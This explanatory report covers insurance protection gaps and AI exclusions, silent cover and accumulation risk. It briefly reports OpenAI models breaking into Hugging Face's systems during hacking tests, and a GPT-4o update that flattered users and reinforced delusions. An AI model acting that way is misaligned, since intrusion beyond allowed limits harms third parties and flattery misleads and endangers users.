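# The insurance protection gap and uncovered losses from AI harms

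## What a protection gap is and how it is measured

A protection gap is the part of an economic loss that insurance does not pay. If a flood does $10 million of damage to a town and insurers pay $4 million, the gap is $6 million, which households, businesses, lenders and taxpayers share. The idea comes from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, and from the Geneva Association, a think tank of insurance chief executives. They developed it for natural catastrophes and later extended it to pandemics and cyber incidents. The term now also describes uninsured losses caused by artificial intelligence, for instance when a company's AI system gives a customer harmful advice and no policy covers the loss. For natural catastrophes, Schernberg (2026), writing for the Geneva Association, reports $7.4 trillion of property losses between 1980 and 2025, two thirds of which were uninsured.

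Economic loss means the whole financial cost of an event, whoever bears it, and insured loss means the part insurers pay. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burnt warehouse and the sales its owner loses while rebuilding. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to other people, and usually the cost of defending the claim. A limit is the most a policy will pay, so a firm with a $5 million limit and a $20 million loss is insured but still has a $15 million gap. Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, spreads the insured part of a loss among more companies but doesn't change the gap.

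### Three measures

The simplest way to measure a protection gap is to subtract insured losses from total losses after disasters have happened. According to Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026), an annual study from the research arm of one of the largest reinsurers, natural catastrophes in 2025 cost $220 billion. Insurance covered $107 billion of that, which left a gap of about $112 billion (the figures are rounded). The gap was 51% of the loss, down from 57% in 2024 and the lowest share on the institute's records. The share fell because more of the losses occurred where people had bought insurance, not because the world had become much better insured in a year. No major hurricane struck the United States in 2025, and two fires in Los Angeles accounted for $40 billion of the insured total.

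The institute also counts fewer losses than the general definition suggests. Its economic losses include damage to buildings, infrastructure and vehicles, and the business interruption that follows directly from that damage. They exclude suppliers' lost earnings, shortfalls in national output, and harm to reputation. Its insured losses exclude life and liability insurance. Leaving out liability insurance hardly matters for an earthquake, since there is usually nobody to sue, but the institute acknowledges that it understates the cost of man-made disasters. Many AI harms are of this kind, because the injured person would seek compensation through a claim against a company.

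In *The Natural Catastrophe Protection Gap*, Holzheu and Turner (2017) write this first measure as G = Σ (L − I), where L is the economic loss from an event, I is the insured loss, and the sum runs over events, countries and years. They object that each year's losses are a random draw. Earthquakes made up 33% of recorded catastrophe losses between 1977 and 2016 but 51% of modelled expected losses. A country that sits on a fault line, buys no earthquake insurance and has gone forty years without a major earthquake would show almost no historical gap.

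Holzheu and Turner, both Swiss Re economists, also define an expected gap, E(G) = Σ [E(L) − E(I)], which replaces the losses that occurred with the average losses a model predicts. Swiss Re's resilience index applies the same approach to premiums, comparing what insurers now collect with what they would need to collect to cover all expected losses. Swiss Re's *The USD 424bn protection gap and adaptation to counter growing exposure* puts the premium shortfall for 2025 at $424 billion, up from $395 billion a year earlier, and the index at 27.3%. These figures imply that the world needed roughly $583 billion of catastrophe premiums and paid about $159 billion.

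Press reports have confused this figure with the first measure. Claims Journal's *Natural-Disaster Insurance Gap Now Tops $420B Globally, Swiss Re Says* gives $424 billion as the value of uninsured losses in 2025. The Royal Gazette's *Protection gap widening, says Swiss Re* also defines the gap as economic losses minus the amount insurance covered. That definition cannot fit the figure, because total losses from natural catastrophes in 2025, insured and uninsured, were only $220 billion. The $424 billion is a sum of premiums that nobody paid, for a modelled average year. Premiums ordinarily include the insurer's costs as well as expected claims, so even in the model a shortfall in premiums does not measure damage. The two figures also cover different perils, since the index leaves out wildfire, the costliest insured event of 2025, for lack of data. Swiss Re warns that its modelled figures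 differ from actual losses, but it has contributed to the confusion. *Growing exposure Closing the protection gap*, by Vanolli, O U and colleagues, introduces the number on the company's website under the heading "Rising uninsured losses".

Unlike these two measures, the Geneva Association's preferred definition considers whether people should have bought the missing insurance. In *The Global Insurance Protection Gap*, Schanz and Wang (2014) defined underinsurance as the insurance that would be economically beneficial minus the insurance that people actually buy. Schanz calls this the most appropriate definition in *Understanding and Addressing Global Insurance Protection Gaps*, but acknowledges that it is subjective and hard to measure. A household with savings will value the same policy differently from one without, and only the buyer knows by how much.

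Researchers have tried to get round the difficulty by benchmarking. Schanz and Wang describe a ratio of a country's premiums to its output, adjusted for income per head and exposure to catastrophes. On that basis, a 2012 report for Lloyd's, the London insurance market, found 17 countries underinsured by $168 billion in total. The method assumes, without testing it, that the benchmark countries buy about the right amount of insurance. In practice, the Geneva Association mostly uses total losses minus insured losses. The organisations that publish these larger figures either sell insurance or represent companies that do, which is a small reason for caution.

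The measures can give very different figures for the same region. Suppose a region expects storm losses of 100 in an average year and insurance covers 40 of them. Insuring another 30 would be worth the price, but owners would do better to bear the remaining 30 themselves or prevent them. If premiums equal expected losses, Swiss Re's method gives a gap of 60 and the Geneva Association's gives 30. If storms then cause losses of 20 in a quiet year and insurers pay 12, the gap measured after the event is 8.

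| Measure | What it subtracts | Invented example | Natural catastrophes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses after events | Insured losses from economic losses | 20 − 12 = 8 | about $112 billion |
| Premium shortfall | Premiums written from premiums needed | 100 − 40 = 60 | $424 billion |
| Beneficial insurance | Cover bought from cover worth buying | 70 − 40 = 30 | no direct measurement |

All of these are true of the same region, so a claim that "the gap is widening" needs a measure and a unit. Swiss Re's index rose from 25.3% in 2015 to 27.3% in 2025, so insurance covered a slightly larger share of the need, but the gap also grew in dollars because there was more property to insure. From here on, "protection gap" means economic losses minus insured losses unless another measure is named.

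### Pandemics and cyber incidents

When governments closed their economies in 2020, people argued over how much of the cost insurers could or should absorb. *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020), written for the Geneva Association, compares the damage with the industry's income. The World Bank forecast that the world would lose $4.5 trillion of output in 2020. Property and casualty insurers, who cover risks such as car accidents and factory fires, collect about $1.6 trillion in premiums a year. Only some $30 billion of that is for business interruption insurance, which replaces a firm's lost income, almost always after physical damage. Insurers would need 150 years of business interruption premiums to cover the lost output. The paper's guess is that insurers would pay out $20 billion to $40 billion, which would make the protection gap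 more than 99% of the lost output.

Both figures in that subtraction are uncertain. Lost output differs from firms' interruption losses, as Schanz and colleagues say in a footnote, not least because government support relieved many businesses. They extrapolated their figure for insured losses from an American estimate. Lockdowns were political decisions with no precedent on that scale, so there was no record from which to model an expected loss the way Swiss Re does for storms.

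The 150-year figure is also less informative than it looks. Industry experts expected a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. Spread over that interval, a $4.5 trillion loss averages about $110 billion to $150 billion a year, which is several times what insurers collect for business interruption but less than a tenth of all property and casualty premiums. Insurers cannot absorb the loss because nearly every policyholder claims at once. Schanz and colleagues put the capital of the world's property and casualty insurers at about $1.6 trillion. They also cite an American insurers' association's estimate that US firms with fewer than 100 employees lost $255 billion to $431 billion a month during lockdown. If those firms had been fully covered, their claims alone would have used up the US industry's capital in two or three months. This comparison makes a stronger case than the 150-year figure,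 and it does not depend on using output as a stand-in.

The protection gap for cyber incidents is harder to measure because estimates of the economic loss differ by a factor of ten or more. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements and the international body of insurance supervisors, reports that insurance covers about 1% of global cyber losses, a figure it takes from a 2023 report by a federation of insurers' associations. It also makes a rougher comparison, between $15.3 billion of cyber insurance premiums in 2024 and estimated annual losses of $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion. Premiums are about 1.5% of losses if losses are $1 trillion, and about 0.15% if they are $10 trillion. The ratio will not change much soon, since Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects premiums of only $16.4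 billion for 2026.

Premiums are an imperfect measure of insured cyber losses. Payouts are normally smaller than premiums, but some cyber claims fall under property policies that don't mention cyber risk, and a count of cyber premiums misses that cover. Loss totals are also uncertain, because firms often have no duty to disclose an incident and good reason not to. Estimates also differ in how they treat indirect harm such as disrupted supply chains and damaged reputations, which Swiss Re's catastrophe figures exclude. The 1% for cyber and the 49% for natural catastrophes are therefore not directly comparable, and the contrast between them probably exaggerates the difference. An older estimate of about 90%, which Schanz takes from Lloyd's, doesn't show that the cyber gap has since grown to 99%, because Lloyd's modelled single large incidents costing up to $53 billion rather than adding up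 a year's losses.

There is better evidence on where the cyber gap lies. Currat and colleagues cite Swiss Re estimates that in North America and Europe 60% to 70% of large companies buy cyber insurance, against 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized ones. For firms that do buy it, the Geneva Association (2026) cites a global study in which 92% of the potentially covered losses that policyholders reported to insurers fell within their cover. Firms presumably report the losses they expect to recover, so the share of all their losses that is covered is likely to be lower. Policy limits can also leave part of the largest losses uninsured. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, put the cost of a 2024 attack at $2.87 billion, while one informal estimate of the largest available limit is about $750 million.

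### Uninsured and uninsurable

A loss is uninsured if no policy pays for it, and uninsurable if no insurer will offer cover at a price that a buyer would accept. Most California households are uninsured against earthquakes, although cover is on sale. Only 12% of residential policies included it in 2024, down from 30% at the time of the Northridge earthquake in 1994. Currat and colleagues class state-sponsored cyber attacks and the breakdown of critical infrastructure as uninsurable, because insurers cannot spread such losses across unconnected customers and might not survive them.

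Schanz and colleagues say that no objective attributes mark a risk as insurable. Insurers apply criteria, but in the end a risk is insurable if a buyer and a seller agree on cover and price. A single event can cause both insurable and uninsurable losses. The report that found pandemic business interruption uninsurable also found pandemic deaths and medical costs insurable, because insurers had long mortality records to work from and hospitals can treat only so many people at once. Insurability can also change over time. Holzheu and Turner recount that insurers ran short of capacity after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and that better models and new capital then restored it.

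Even where cover is available, it can be sensible to leave a loss uninsured. Holzheu and Turner put insurers' costs other than claims at around 30% of premiums in many property lines. Leaving aside profit and investment income, a customer then pays about $143 for every $100 of expected claims. Paying that much is reasonable for losses that could ruin the customer, but not for small ones such as a broken window. Jan Mossin showed in 1968 that full insurance is not optimal when the premium includes a markup of this kind over expected claims. Insurers also want customers to keep some of the risk so that they continue to take care.

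The headline measure of a protection gap can overstate the need for insurance. For example, about 85% of world merchandise trade goes without trade credit insurance, which pays a seller when a customer defaults. But Schanz and colleagues reproduce an estimate that around two thirds of the trade in goods is between companies in the same group, and that much of the rest is with governments or long-standing partners whose credit the seller has no reason to doubt.

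Other losses are cheaper to prevent. Swiss Re reviewed American flood and storm defence projects and found a median projected benefit of $1.86 for each dollar spent. These are planners' forecasts for approved projects, so the average possible project would do worse. There is firmer evidence from Alabama, where homes built to a stronger standard had 55% to 70% fewer claims after Hurricane Sally in 2020. Such prevention narrows the gap by reducing losses, even if nobody buys more insurance. Schernberg therefore aims for an "efficient and socially acceptable level" of uninsured loss, and puts risk reduction ahead of extending cover.

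Some of the gap is still a failure. People underestimate the risk of rare disasters, and they count on the government to help. In one study of American homeowners that Holzheu and Turner cite, each extra dollar of average disaster aid was associated with people taking out about $6 less insurance. Some Californian households without earthquake cover may have weighed the premium against their savings, and others may never have thought about it, but the 12% figure does not separate the two groups.

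## AI losses that insurers exclude, and who pays instead

A business can lack cover for a loss even if it has bought insurance, because insurers can attach exclusions, which remove named kinds of loss from a policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, wrote three ready-made exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They became available to American insurers in January 2026. Most American general liability insurers build their policies on ISO's forms.

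General liability insurance is the ordinary policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It also pays for "personal and advertising injury", a list of other wrongs that includes defamation.

### What the exclusions remove

| Form | Policy it amends | What it removes, if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
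| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

Insurers can choose whether to use Verisk's exclusion forms, which share one definition of generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big I, defines it as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses.

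Suppose a shop's chatbot injures one customer by giving dangerous advice and falsely calls another a thief. If the shop's policy includes CG 40 48, the insurer still pays for the injury but not the defamation, and if it includes CG 40 47, the insurer pays for neither. Neither form affects a customer who only loses money on the chatbot's advice, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover purely financial losses. The shop would need errors and omissions (E&O) insurance for those, which covers mistakes in professional or technical services.

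W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for E&O policies and policies that protect directors and officers. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by any person or entity. Its definition of AI is also broader. According to Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, a law firm's advice to policyholders, the definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions.

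*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that passes a whole run of defective parts. The camera sorts parts and doesn't write or draw anything, so it is probably not generative AI under the ISO definition, although an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response. Berkley's definition plainly includes it.

The two wordings also differ when a lawsuit merely mentions AI. Suppose a shopper sues after being hurt by a falling shelf, and the complaint mentions that the manager drafts staff notices with a chatbot. CG 40 47 applies only if the injury arose out of generative AI, and the notices had nothing to do with the shelf, so the insurer should pay. The insurer would have a much better case for refusing if the complaint said that the chatbot had written the shelf's assembly instructions and left out a bracket.

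Berkley's exclusion is written for other policies, but its language can be applied to the same facts. Because of the word "alleged", the insurer could refuse the claim about the assembly instructions even if the shop proved that nobody had used a chatbot. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and concludes that an insurer can invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff asserts any AI involvement, however weakly. An insurer might well try, but the wording doesn't clearly support it, because the claim must still be "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the alleged use, and a claim about a shelf is not based on staff notices.

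It is uncertain how courts will read either wording. Jones Day points to the established rule that courts interpret exclusions narrowly, in favour of cover. But Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that a literal reading of "arising out of" could extend the ISO forms well beyond their obvious targets. They compared 55 AI threats with the published wordings and found that Berkley's exclusion captured 39 and the ISO forms only three, though the ISO count includes only threats that the public wording captures directly.

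### Filings, approvals and live policies

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that the applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

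These are counts of requests and companies, not policies. An insurer files a form to get a regulator's permission to use it. A customer loses cover only when the insurer adds the exclusion to their policy, usually at renewal. AIG, one of the largest American commercial insurers, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion.

There is much less evidence about policies in force. PYMNTS reports that exclusions began taking effect in January 2026, but gives no number. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, said in an article in the trade magazine Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, though any new ISO exclusion attracts a lot of interest. According to a law firm that PYMNTS cites, ISO forms underlie roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies. The exclusions could therefore spread widely,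 but that figure doesn't measure how many policies include them now.

Some of the forecasts come from people who would gain from wide adoption of the exclusions. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance, told Big I that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. Insurers have a commercial reason to hold back, since nearly every business now uses AI and a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. A broker at Gallagher says in *Ill-Fitting AI Coverage* (Banham, 2025) that buyers could negotiate cover for most AI risks at the time. But state approvals may understate how widely AI exclusions are used, because they generally miss surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks and mostly don't need a regulator's consent to their wording. Big I reports that some of these insurers were using AI exclusions before the ISO forms took effect.

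On July 10, 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or making payments with little supervision. Most such agents run on language models, so the existing definition probably already includes them. A separate form could still settle disputes about harm from an agent's actions rather than its writing.

### What cover remains

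The figure most often used to show how little AI cover exists comes from a table in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a Geneva Association report (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). The table has 112 cells, one for each combination of 14 AI risks and eight lines of corporate insurance. The report rates cover in each cell as available, limited, or excluded unless the buyer adds a customised extension. CSIS counts 90 excluded cells (80%), 9 limited and 13 available. A count of the cells in the report's web version gives 83 excluded (74%), 19 limited and 10 available.

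Neither percentage measures the protection gap, because a firm needs cover for a risk in only one line of insurance. An employment policy doesn't cover patent infringement, for example, but firms don't buy it for that. The excluded share can even rise when another risk gains cover. The table has no column for crime insurance, which covers stolen money. If a ninth column showed crime insurance covering that risk and none of the other 13, the excluded share would rise from 74% to 76%.

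It is more useful to take each risk and look for the best cover in any of the eight lines.

| Best cover in any line | AI risks |
|---|---|
| Available (9) | Faulty products or services; copyright and trademark infringement; patent infringement; discrimination; defamation; privacy and security breaches; product recall; business interruption; breach of directors' duties |
| Limited (2) | Bodily injury; property damage |
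| Excluded in all eight (3) | Loss of financial assets; market manipulation; autonomous weapons |

Crime insurance covers the lost financial assets, according to the table. That leaves two of the 14 risks, market manipulation and autonomous weapons, without cover. Both tend to involve deliberate harm, which liability insurers commonly exclude whether or not AI plays a part.

The table is too old to show insurers' retreat from AI, which is how CSIS uses it. Jia and colleagues adapted it from a fact sheet by the insurance broker Aon, which the Food and Drink Federation (2023) hosts on its website. Aon described the ratings as "common coverage starting points" and compiled them more than two years before the ISO exclusions took effect. The table still helps show where those exclusions matter most. Bodily injury and property damage had only limited cover to begin with, under general liability,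 product liability and cyber policies. A firm whose insurer attaches both CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 loses two of those three kinds of cover when generative AI causes the harm.

Counting by risk has the opposite weakness. It can make the gap look too small, because a firm may not have bought the cover that is on sale, or may not have bought enough. For faulty products or services, the table rates only technology and professional liability cover as available. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that technology E&O policies are meant for companies that supply AI tools, not those that deploy them. A retailer with a chatbot may therefore have no such policy.

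Leung and colleagues found a very different share using a larger grid, which sets their 55 threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the 461 cells where insurers had taken a public position, 53% offered cover, 28% neither granted nor excluded it, and 20% excluded it. More than half of the 26 columns are AI-specific insurance products, which largely explains the contrast with CSIS's 80%. They also counted a marketing page that names a risk as evidence of cover, so they call their 53% an upper bound.

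Specialist products fill some of the gaps. Testudo's policy covers injury and property damage caused by reliance on AI outputs, which CG 40 47 excludes, but it is not for companies that develop AI or sell it as a service. Another insurer, AXA XL, has a generative AI extension that covers firms that build or deploy their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

Specialist policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums of a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars, according to PYMNTS. Armilla, which sells through Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. These limits are ample for most single mistakes, such as the wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. But CSIS also lists a $110 million defamation claim against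 Google over its AI search summaries. If a claim of that size succeeded in full, the largest specialist policy would leave $60 million unpaid. Kalinich told a US Senate subcommittee on Aon's behalf that AI-specific limits were too small for larger clients (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). Many small claims can also exhaust a limit. If Lyons's faulty camera led to a thousand claims of $100,000 each, they would total $100 million, twice the largest limit.

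### Who bears the loss

A liability loss, L, divides into four parts according to who pays:

L = I + F + S + V

Of the total loss, insurers pay I, the responsible firms pay F from their own funds, the state pays S (for instance when a public hospital treats an injured person), and the victims bear V. The protection gap is F + S + V. The gap is therefore the same whether a firm pays a $10 million loss entirely from its own funds or the victims bear all of it.

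Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. CSIS reports that the money comes from the company's balance sheet. If that is right, the whole sum was uninsured, but the copyright holders still receive compensation. They may bear some of the loss themselves, because a negotiated settlement can be less than the harm done.

The settlement is 30 times the largest specialist limit. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged more cover, up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, through Aon. Even if all of it applied, OpenAI would have to find another $1.2 billion to pay a settlement the size of Anthropic's. WTW's *Insuring the AI age* (2025) notes that very large AI developers often insure part of their own risk. Some companies do this through a captive, an insurer they own, and CSIS says that OpenAI and Anthropic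 have both reportedly explored this option. Claims paid by a captive still belong in F, except for any part it passes on to outside reinsurers.

Businesses that deploy AI are often in a weaker position because developers limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, and CSIS describes other developers' terms as comparable. The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google agree to protect their business customers against infringement claims, so the developer bears that part of the loss. They make no such promise about injury, discrimination or defamation.

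Suppose a hardware shop pays $200,000 a year for a chatbot, and the chatbot tells customers to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas. The injuries cost $5 million. The shop can recover at most $200,000 from its supplier, its general liability policy carries the CG 40 47 exclusion for generative AI, and it can raise $1 million before it goes bankrupt. Insurers pay nothing, the two firms pay a total of $1.2 million, and the victims and the state bear the remaining $3.8 million. If the shop had a $2 million specialist policy, the firms would still pay $1.2 million, but the victims and the state would bear $1.8 million, because the entire payout would cover losses that the firms would not have paid for.

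If Anthropic had held a $300 million policy that covered its settlement, the protection gap would have shrunk by $300 million, but the copyright holders would have received the same amount. The company and its investors would have benefited. Insurance matters most to victims when the responsible firm cannot pay, so an uninsured loss at a small deployer is usually more worrying than one of the same size at a rich developer.

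The injured customers can also try to sue the developer directly, since they never agreed to the supplier's terms and the liability cap does not ordinarily bind them. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, for example, have sued OpenAI. Such plaintiffs still have to prove that the developer is legally responsible, and Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, finds that the organisation using an AI system is generally responsible for its outputs.

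The victim of an AI harm may have no contract with the AI's developer. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI, so no contract capped OpenAI's liability or gave Hugging Face a right to payment. Hugging Face asked for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for the wider community's defences, a figure that does not measure the damage. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

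Haran Segram, a finance professor at New York University, said such liability "sits on nobody's books". That may be true of the accounts, but Hugging Face bore the cost of investigating and repairing the break-in from the first day. Its insurer would pay some of that cost if a cyber policy covered the intrusion. OpenAI would bear it if it chose to pay or a court found it liable.

The AI protection gap is hard to express in money because the most widely circulated statistics count lawsuits and incidents, not the amounts lost. American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to data from Testudo, and the Stanford AI Index tracked 362 AI incidents in 2025. Kalinich told the Senate that insurers lacked enough loss history for deepfake fraud, false statements by AI models and faults in autonomous robots. Measuring the gap would require insurers to record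 which of their ordinary claims involved AI, and companies to disclose how much they had paid out of their own funds. Both sets of records would still omit victims who never make a claim.

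## AI losses that are covered but not priced

An older policy without an AI exclusion may still pay for a loss that AI caused. This is called silent cover because the wording neither includes nor excludes AI losses, so a claim depends on the policy's general terms. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, places most of it in cyber and technology E&O policies. Gallagher Re also lists general, professional and product liability policies that insurers wrote before AI was common. Insurers price such policies on facts like a customer's revenue, headcount and past claims, which don't show how much work the customer has since handed to AI.

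Silent cover can hide a protection gap, even though the customer seems to be getting extra cover for free. The loss looks insured until a court reads the policy narrowly or the insurer runs out of money.

Suppose an accounting firm has a professional liability policy that covers negligent errors in professional services and doesn't mention AI. The policy has a $5 million limit and a $25,000 retention for each claim. The firm's AI agent makes the same mistake in 400 tax returns, and each client loses $20,000, for a total of $8 million. If a court treats the mistakes as one claim, the insurer pays the full $5 million and the gap is $3 million. If the court treats them as 400 claims, each one falls below the retention, so the insurer pays nothing and the gap is $8 million.

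Policies usually contain clauses that group related errors, but courts have tended to look for a shared time and place when applying them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that these tests suit software badly. They cite the attacks of September 11, 2001, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Their report is the work of a coalition of insurers, brokers and researchers led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurance firm.

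The customer may also discover that it bought the wrong policy. Fenwick's lawyers say that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology behind it. If an AI hiring tool rejects older applicants, their discrimination claim falls under employment practices insurance, whereas a claim over the same tool leaking their personal data falls under a cyber policy. Insurers are now narrowing each of these policies separately, sometimes by changing a definition instead of adding a conspicuous exclusion, so the customer may not notice until it makes a claim.

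### How much of the exposure is silent

Trout and colleagues say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. They give no method for the figure, which comes from a fact sheet by Aon, the broker whose earlier fact sheet supplied the Geneva Association's table of AI cover. They list the newer fact sheet as consulted in December 2025, three months before the date they give for the figure. Three of the co-authors work for Aon, so their citing the figure doesn't independently confirm it.

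The 90% figure comes without a method, so it's unclear what it is a share of. Exposure could mean the number of policies, the sum of their limits, or the claims an insurer expects to pay. A high share is plausible under any of these definitions because specialist AI policies are few and small. But the share doesn't measure the size of the exposure, and it can fall while the protection gap grows. Suppose silent policies would pay $90 million of AI losses and affirmative policies, which expressly cover AI, would pay $10 million. If insurers then exclude half of the silent cover, the silent share falls from 90% to 82%, and customers lose $45 million of cover.

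Underwriters are hardly better informed. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's, surveyed its members in mid-2025 because it had no market data on AI underwriting or claims. According to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*, 144 people from the firms that manage Lloyd's syndicates responded, 94% of them underwriters. The published analysis covers professional indemnity (the British name for professional liability), cyber, product recall, and accident and health insurance. In the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), the scenario with the highest potential impact is in professional indemnity, where AI gives a client bad advice or service and the client loses money, much as in the accounting example.

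Nearly half of the respondents thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents, and they infer that underwriters are underestimating the risk. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, because Deloitte asked about agents while the association asked about AI, and a firm can manage its risks adequately without having a mature system for governing agents. Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that underwriters choose their customers, but they doubt that this explains the whole difference. Without claims data, nobody can tell whether the underwriters were right.

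### Nine criteria of insurability

An insurer that found all its silent cover could start charging for it, if AI losses are insurable. Insurers often judge insurability by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Five are actuarial: losses should occur at random, the largest possible loss should be bearable, the average loss should be moderate, losses should be frequent enough to estimate, and the customer shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer does. The two market criteria are that premiums are adequate but affordable and that coverage limits are high enough to be useful. The last two are that the cover fits public policy and that the law permits it.

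Jia and colleagues rate generative AI worst on three of the nine criteria: maximum possible loss, average loss, and information asymmetry (the gap between what the customer and the insurer know). (CSIS cites the same assessment but at one point lists loss frequency in place of average loss, although Jia and colleagues expect AI losses to become frequent enough to estimate in the medium term.) They describe the ratings as subjective, and the one for average loss seems the least well supported. They base it on how costly AI incidents can be and on how little history insurers have from which to estimate the average. But insurers cover aircraft, which are very costly to lose, and every new risk starts without a history.

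Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites the precedent of nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. The precedent supports deliberately covering AI and studying the risk. It is less reassuring about silent cover, because the nuclear insurers knew what they were covering and sent engineers to inspect the plants.

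Information asymmetry is a more serious problem. Suppose half of an insurer's customers test their AI systems carefully and expect losses of $5,000 a year, while the other half don't and expect $15,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $10,000. The careful customers may then leave, and the insurer would have to charge the rest $15,000. This process is known as adverse selection. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in six countries, the firms that used generative AI most, or had suffered severe failures, showed the most demand for cover. Jia and colleagues see this as a possible sign of adverse selection, although a firm with more at stake also has a good reason to want insurance.

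Trout notes that insurers can test a live AI system cheaply by attacking it, which nobody can do with a nuclear power plant. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental of the failures and argues that fixing it would make all the others easier to fix. But better information would only partly help with the maximum possible loss. An insurer that learned all its customers use the same model could turn some of them away, but the losses of those it kept would still occur together.

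### One defect, many claims

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces claims under many policies at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is $1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $10 million. Claims will rarely cost more than $130 million in a year.

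Now suppose that all the policyholders use the same AI model and that only a defect in the model can cause the loss. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims. If the policyholders are split equally among three models, each with an independent 1% chance of a defect, a year with claims becomes about three times as likely and a third as costly.

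| Cause of the losses | Expected cost per year | Standard deviation | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | $100 million | about $10 million | rarely above $130 million |
| Separate defects in three models | $100 million | about $570 million | $3.3 billion or more, with a 3% chance |
| A defect in one model | $100 million | about $1 billion | $10 billion, with a 1% chance |

Even weakly correlated losses can cause trouble. If ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 + 9,999ρ). A correlation of 0.01 raises it tenfold, to about $100 million.

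An insurer that believed the losses were independent might hold $150 million to pay claims and consider itself very safe. If the model failed, the insurer could pay only 1.5 cents of each dollar claimed. The protection gap would be $9.85 billion, even though every customer had a valid policy.

A loss that is easy to insure for one customer can become uninsurable for 10,000, because holding enough money to be sure of paying them all is expensive. In this example, the insurer would need about $10 billion. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, that would add $500 million to the annual cost. This is $50,000 per customer, to cover an expected loss of $10,000 each. A large reinsurer could charge less, because the same capital could also back hurricane insurance and other unrelated risks.

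Nobody knows how closely real AI losses are linked. Trout and colleagues write in their summary that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. That figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It describes the market in which businesses pay to connect their own software to a provider's models, and doesn't count deployed systems. The report later lists the share of AI agents that rely on the same three providers among the things nobody systematically tracks.

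Even customers of one provider don't all depend on the same model, since each provider sells several that fail in different ways. Most application developers also keep a second provider ready in case the first stops working. This protects them during an outage, but not when a model keeps running and gives wrong answers. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, made the model so flattering that it sometimes reinforced users' delusions, and the company withdrew the update a week later. Trout and colleagues find that researchers have demonstrated flaws that could affect many AI systems at once, but that none has yet caused a major loss.

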